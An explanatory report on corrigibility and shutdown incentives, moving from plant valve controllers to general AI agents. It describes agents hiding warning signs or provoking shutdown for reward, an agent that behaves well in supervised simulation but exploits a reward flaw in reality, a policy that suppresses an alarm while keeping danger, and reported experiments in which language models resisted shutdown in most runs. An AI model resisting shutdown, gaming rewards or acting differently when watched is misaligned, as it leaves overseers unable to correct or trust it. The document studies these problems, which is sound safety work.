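
These measures are less reliable if the controller works against them. A controller that maximises reward can do this without any instinct for self-preservation, because an override changes how much reward it collects. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override hinders an agent in pursuing almost any fixed goal.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out four requirements for a cooperative agent. The agent would tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it would not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It would also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure any new systems it built were correctable too.

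They then studied the simplest form of correction, a stop button. The agent receives one reward for its task and another for stopping when somebody presses the button. The second reward is hard to set. In an invented example, a controller earns 100 points if it keeps running, and operators press the button 20% of the time. The controller can give up 2 of those points to either hide a warning sign, which lowers the chance of a stop to 5%, or cause trouble, which raises it to 50%.

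| Reward for stopping | Do neither | Hide the warning sign | Cause trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 90 | **95.6** | 74 |
| 100 points | **100** | 98.1 | 99 |
| 150 points | 110 | 100.6 | **124** |

The controller gains by preventing a stop if the reward for stopping is too low, and by provoking one if the reward is too high. It leaves the button alone only in the middle row, where the reward is neither too low nor too high.

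The right reward for stopping changes as the agent's prospects change. Under one solution, called utility indifference, an agent that has to stop receives the reward it would have expected from continuing. Soares and colleagues found two problems with this method.

The first problem is that the agent has no reason to keep the button working. In the paper's example, an agent writes the control software for heavy machinery on a construction site. It would not accept even slight inconvenience to make the machines obey a stop command, because the compensation offsets any penalty.

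Second, the agent can gain by arranging its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it earns 5 points on average. If it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The compensation for shutdown is based on those cases, so the plan appears to be worth 10 points.

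Soares and colleagues also ask what stopping should mean in the middle of a job. Halting every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while taking apart an unfinished structure could require the agent to keep working for days. Designers also can't just tell the agent to preserve its shutdown button "at all costs", since it might waste resources checking the button again and again.

Later work suggests that adjusting a single reward will not solve this. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward total can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a broad class of problems in which the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its reward. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), that paper instead proposes ranking the agent's objectives in a strict order. Predictive control gives hard limits the same kind of priority over production.

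### How learning programs respond to overrides

Whether a controller learns to avoid overrides depends partly on its learning algorithm. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for bringing a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outside work more important.

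Two standard algorithms treat such interruptions differently. Both estimate an action's value by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes next:

Q-learning: estimate = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: estimate = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

γ is the discount factor. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the best next action is worth 10, but an operator imposes one worth 2. Q-learning computes 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, as if nobody had intervened. Sarsa computes 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so it learns to avoid situations where operators intervene. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with Safe Sarsa, which replaces the imposed action in the formula with one that the program's own policy would have chosen.

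The proof for these algorithms assumes that the program can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. A cracked well breaks the first assumption, and no company would let a program keep trying every action. The result also extends to an idealised agent that can make unrecoverable mistakes. But that guarantee compares the agent with the best possible behaviour from its current state, so it does not count the damage the agent has already done.

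*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test problems, linked the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about another policy, as Q-learning does. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this explanation is wrong, because a version of Sarsa much like Orseau and Armstrong's also ignores interventions. The difference depends on the quantity that the algorithm maximises.

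One of their experiments resembles the way companies test controllers before installing them. An agent can do a task in reality or in a simulation, and in both it can exploit a flaw in the reward. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation and aborts the real task if the policy exploits the flaw there. The algorithms responded in three ways, and each did the same in all 100 training runs:

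- **Q-learning and the modified Sarsa** tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, and the supervisor caught them.
- **Ordinary Sarsa** chose the simulation, where nobody would abort the task.
- **Evolution strategies**, which try out variations of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward, behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality.

The last group received the most reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and the modified Sarsa arguably preferable because those algorithms made the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

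Ignoring interventions also has a drawback. In another test, an agent could drink whisky, which made many of its later moves random. The algorithms that left their off switch alone drank the whisky, because they also ignored its effect on their actions. A plant controller trained the same way might ignore a sticking valve, which makes the valve's actual movement differ from the command. Engineers can avoid this by recording operator overrides separately from equipment faults and treating only the faults as part of the process.

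### Fixed and retrained controllers

A policy trained in a simulator that doesn't model human operators never loses reward because of an override, so training doesn't teach it to avoid overrides. This remains true as long as engineers leave the policy unchanged, as they appear to have done at Yokkaichi.

A controller can work against a correction by accident. Suppose an operator reduces the flow of one raw material to cool a reactor, while the controller still sets the flow of another. The controller responds to falling production by adding more of the second material, which cancels part of the operator's correction. To prevent this, an override has to cover every valve that could counteract the correction.

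Retraining on plant records is riskier if overrides appear in them only as lost production. In this invented example, a company compares three ways of running a reactor:

| Way of running the reactor | Output without an override | Days with an override | Output on those days | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, with the temperature alarm sounding | 100 tonnes | 50% | 60 tonnes | 80 tonnes |
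| cooler | 90 tonnes | none | – | 90 tonnes |
| hot, but with the monitored temperature just below the alarm | 98 tonnes | none | – | **98 tonnes** |

A program that maximises recorded output would choose the third way, which keeps most of the danger and removes the warning. An algorithm that ignores overrides would choose the first, so operators would have to keep stepping in, but they could see the problem. Neither would run the reactor cooler, as the operators wanted. Engineers can get that result only by finding out why operators intervened and changing the reward or the limits.

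The same bias can arise without retraining. If a company installs several fixed policies in turn and keeps the one with the highest output, it partly selects for policies that operators don't override. This selection resembles the evolution strategies in Langlois and Everitt's experiment.

### What deferring to an operator is worth

An override can also tell the controller something, because it suggests that the operator expects a bad result. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse an agent that tries to serve a person's interests but is unsure what they are. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Its incentive to defer is:

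incentive = expected value of deferring − the better of acting immediately and switching off

Suppose an action on a well gains $2 million with probability 0.9 and loses $10 million otherwise. Acting immediately is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = $0.8 million on average. If the operator stops a share *b* of the bad actions and a share *g* of the good ones, deferring is worth:

0.9 × (1 − *g*) × 2 − 0.1 × (1 − *b*) × 10

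| Who decides | Bad actions stopped | Good actions stopped | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the controller alone | none | none | $0.8 million |
| a perfect operator | all | none | $1.8 million |
| a fairly good operator | half | a tenth | $1.12 million |
| a poor operator | a fifth | three tenths | $0.46 million |

Deferring is worthwhile here if *b*, the share of bad actions the operator stops, is more than 1.8 times *g*, the share of good actions the operator stops. For example, an operator who stops 10% of good actions has to stop more than 18% of bad ones.

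Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind never gains by disabling its off switch if the person always decides correctly. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, whether the agent gains depends on how uncertain it is and how good the person's decisions are. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

A controller that overestimates its chance of success can also bypass an operator who would have helped. If it estimates that chance at 0.99 when it is really 0.9, it calculates that acting immediately is worth $1.88 million and deferring to the fairly good operator is worth $1.73 million. It therefore acts alone, although deferring is really worth $0.32 million more. However, making the controller as uncertain as possible would leave it less able to choose useful actions.

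The best choice also depends on the size of the loss. If the bad outcome costs $30 million, acting alone loses $1.2 million on average. Deferring to the fairly good operator gains $0.12 million on average, while deferring to the poor one loses $1.14 million, so the controller should not act if only the poor operator is available. If a company lets its operators' skills fade, their overrides become less reliable and the agent has less reason to accept them.

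The game has important limits, since it involves a single decision and the person's choice is the agent's only source of new information. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also points out that the agent must already be trying to serve the person's interests, and that building such an agent is a difficult open problem. The controllers in today's plants maximise a reward that engineers chose in advance and don't use overrides as evidence that the reward is wrong, so engineers have to make that inference themselves.

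*The Oversight Game* considers a different problem, in which human oversight is limited and the agent must choose when to act and when to ask. In the example above, asking the fairly good operator adds $0.32 million, so asking is worthwhile only if the interruption costs less than that.

### The value of keeping options open

Deferring to the operator has value because the operator may know something useful, and waiting can have value because useful information may arrive later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Development is hard to reverse, but preserving the land keeps both options open while people learn more. The OECD explains that the value of this flexibility, called quasi-option value, depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

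Suppose a company can begin a large injection programme now or wait a year for a seismic survey. The programme gains $20 million with probability 0.7 and otherwise strands oil worth $30 million, so starting now has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = $5 million. If the survey shows for certain which case applies, the company can wait and inject only in the good case. At a 10% discount rate, waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 ÷ 1.1 = $12.7 million, less the cost of the survey.

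A planner who ignored the survey would value the same programme a year later at $4.5 million and start immediately. The difference between $12.7 million and $4.5 million, about $8.2 million, is the quasi-option value. A standard optimiser that compares fixed plans leaves this value out because none of those plans changes after the survey.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not development went ahead. In a reservoir, some of the most useful information comes from injecting water and measuring the response, so waiting may teach the company little, and a small trial could be better. Suppose the company injects at a tenth of the scale for a year, learns which case applies and expands only if the result is good. The trial is worth $0.5 million on average and the later expansion $11.5 million, for a total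 of about $12 million. This works only if a small trial causes proportionately small damage and reveals what would happen at full scale.

### Learning to avoid irreversible steps

Researchers have tried to make reinforcement learning programs account for irreversibility directly. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) gives the program a constant reward in irreversible states that is lower than any normal reward. Suppose the lowest normal reward is 0, the reward in an irreversible state is −1 per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. An irreversible state is then worth −1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = −100 points, while every reversible path is worth at least 0.

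The program asks a person for help when it appears to be stuck. The person resets it and labels which of its recent states were irreversible. Because the program cannot leave an irreversible state without help, a search that repeatedly halves the record can find the first such state among 1,000 steps with about ten labels. The method suits a robot that a person can pick up and put back, but not a cracked well, which cannot be reset.

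*Learning to Undo* (2025) combines an estimate of whether an action is reversible with a rollback that returns the program to an earlier state. In two benchmark environments, the method had over 99% fewer catastrophic failures and illegal actions than ordinary Q-learning, and earned 55–66% more reward. Rollback was the critical part, and one way of estimating reversibility even did harm without it. The results are therefore weak evidence for how the method would perform in a chemical plant, where no command can return a reacted mixture to its earlier state.

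*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested rollback, learned recovery policies and several safe-learning methods as escape from a trap became harder. As reversibility fell, every method that had to learn without outside resets ended up in the trap, while programs that received resets kept learning. In a control version with the same layout but weaker forces, the program can always escape. This supports the conclusion that irreversibility, rather than the complexity of the layout, caused the failures.

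These results support training in a simulator, which can be reset after any mistake, and keeping the policy fixed in the plant. The simulator then has to represent the irreversible event correctly. If it leaves out the pressure at which rock cracks, the program can't learn to stay below it.

A controller can also be too cautious. Drilling a foot of rock is irreversible, and so are many of the reactions that make a plant's products. A controller that avoided every irreversible step would do no useful work, so the penalty has to apply only to harmful changes.

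The size of the penalty also determines how much risk the controller accepts. If an action gains $2 million when it succeeds, a penalty equivalent to $10 million lets the controller accept a risk of failure of up to about 17%, while a penalty of $100 million lowers that limit to about 2%. If the real loss is $10 million, the larger penalty makes the controller refuse the action in the off-switch example, which was worth $0.8 million on average. Too large a penalty may also lead operators to switch the controller off because it does so little.

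### From valve controllers to general agents

The policy at Yokkaichi can only move two valves. It cannot disable a switch or mislead an operator, and nothing suggests that it represents its operators at all. Its good record is therefore very weak evidence of whether a more general agent would accept correction. Soares and colleagues likewise argue that simple agents are easy to stop, and that the problem begins when an agent can consider disabling its shutdown button, persuading people not to press it, or building another agent without one.

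Forbidding specific actions is also harder with a more general agent. Engineers can list what a two-valve controller might do, but a general agent may find routes that nobody listed. Soares and colleagues compare adding a penalty for each known form of deception to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They object that this approach rewards the agent for finding a form of deception that the penalties miss.

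Researchers still dispute how likely a general agent is to resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the usual arguments for expecting resistance need further assumptions. Self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals but conflict with others, such as respect for human wishes. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing could do harm. An agent that cares about that harm then has a reason to stop, even if it preferred to continue before the request.

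In experiments that Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88–95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated resistance in three leading models. Thorstad adds that the task involved no significant harm and that one experiment cannot support broad conclusions. These models are also no longer the most capable.

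Thorstad is concerned with existential catastrophe and accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. A plant or a well needs a stricter standard, because a much smaller failure can kill people. Operators may also have no time to give reasons. A driller who takes over during a kick gives a bare command, which is closer to the first version of the experiment than to a clear, explained request.

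Correction is also harder when the agent and its operator have different information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent serving a person's interests may then gain by disabling its off switch, even when the person is perfectly rational. A drilling agent might have newer pressure data than the driller and calculate that the order to stop is a mistake, while the driller might know that the pressure sensor has just failed. According to the paper, simple attempts to encourage deference, such as sharing more data, can backfire.

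Designs that remove the incentive to resist have their own drawbacks. One approach trains agents to be neutral about how long they keep running. In Thorstad's example, pressing a button extends a small game from two steps to five and lets the agent collect more coins. An ordinary learner presses it, but a neutral agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one. A plant owner usually wants the long run, so this neutrality could be expensive. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a method that works with any goal and says the method meets four of Soares and colleagues' five criteria for the stop button, with an extension for the fifth.

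The timing condition applies to general agents as well as simple controllers, because a blowout preventer takes just as long to close whichever one made the mistake. The evidence about inattentive operators and false measurements also applies, since it concerns people and instruments rather than the type of controller. A more capable agent could be easier to correct if it recognised irreversible steps earlier and asked for approval, but harder to correct if it acted faster than people could follow.

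The language-model agents tested on simulated plants fall between the two cases. They run on general models, but engineers limit them to a short list of actions and can prevent them from tampering with the off switch. Even then, an operator who believes an agent's wrong diagnosis may decide not to use the switch.
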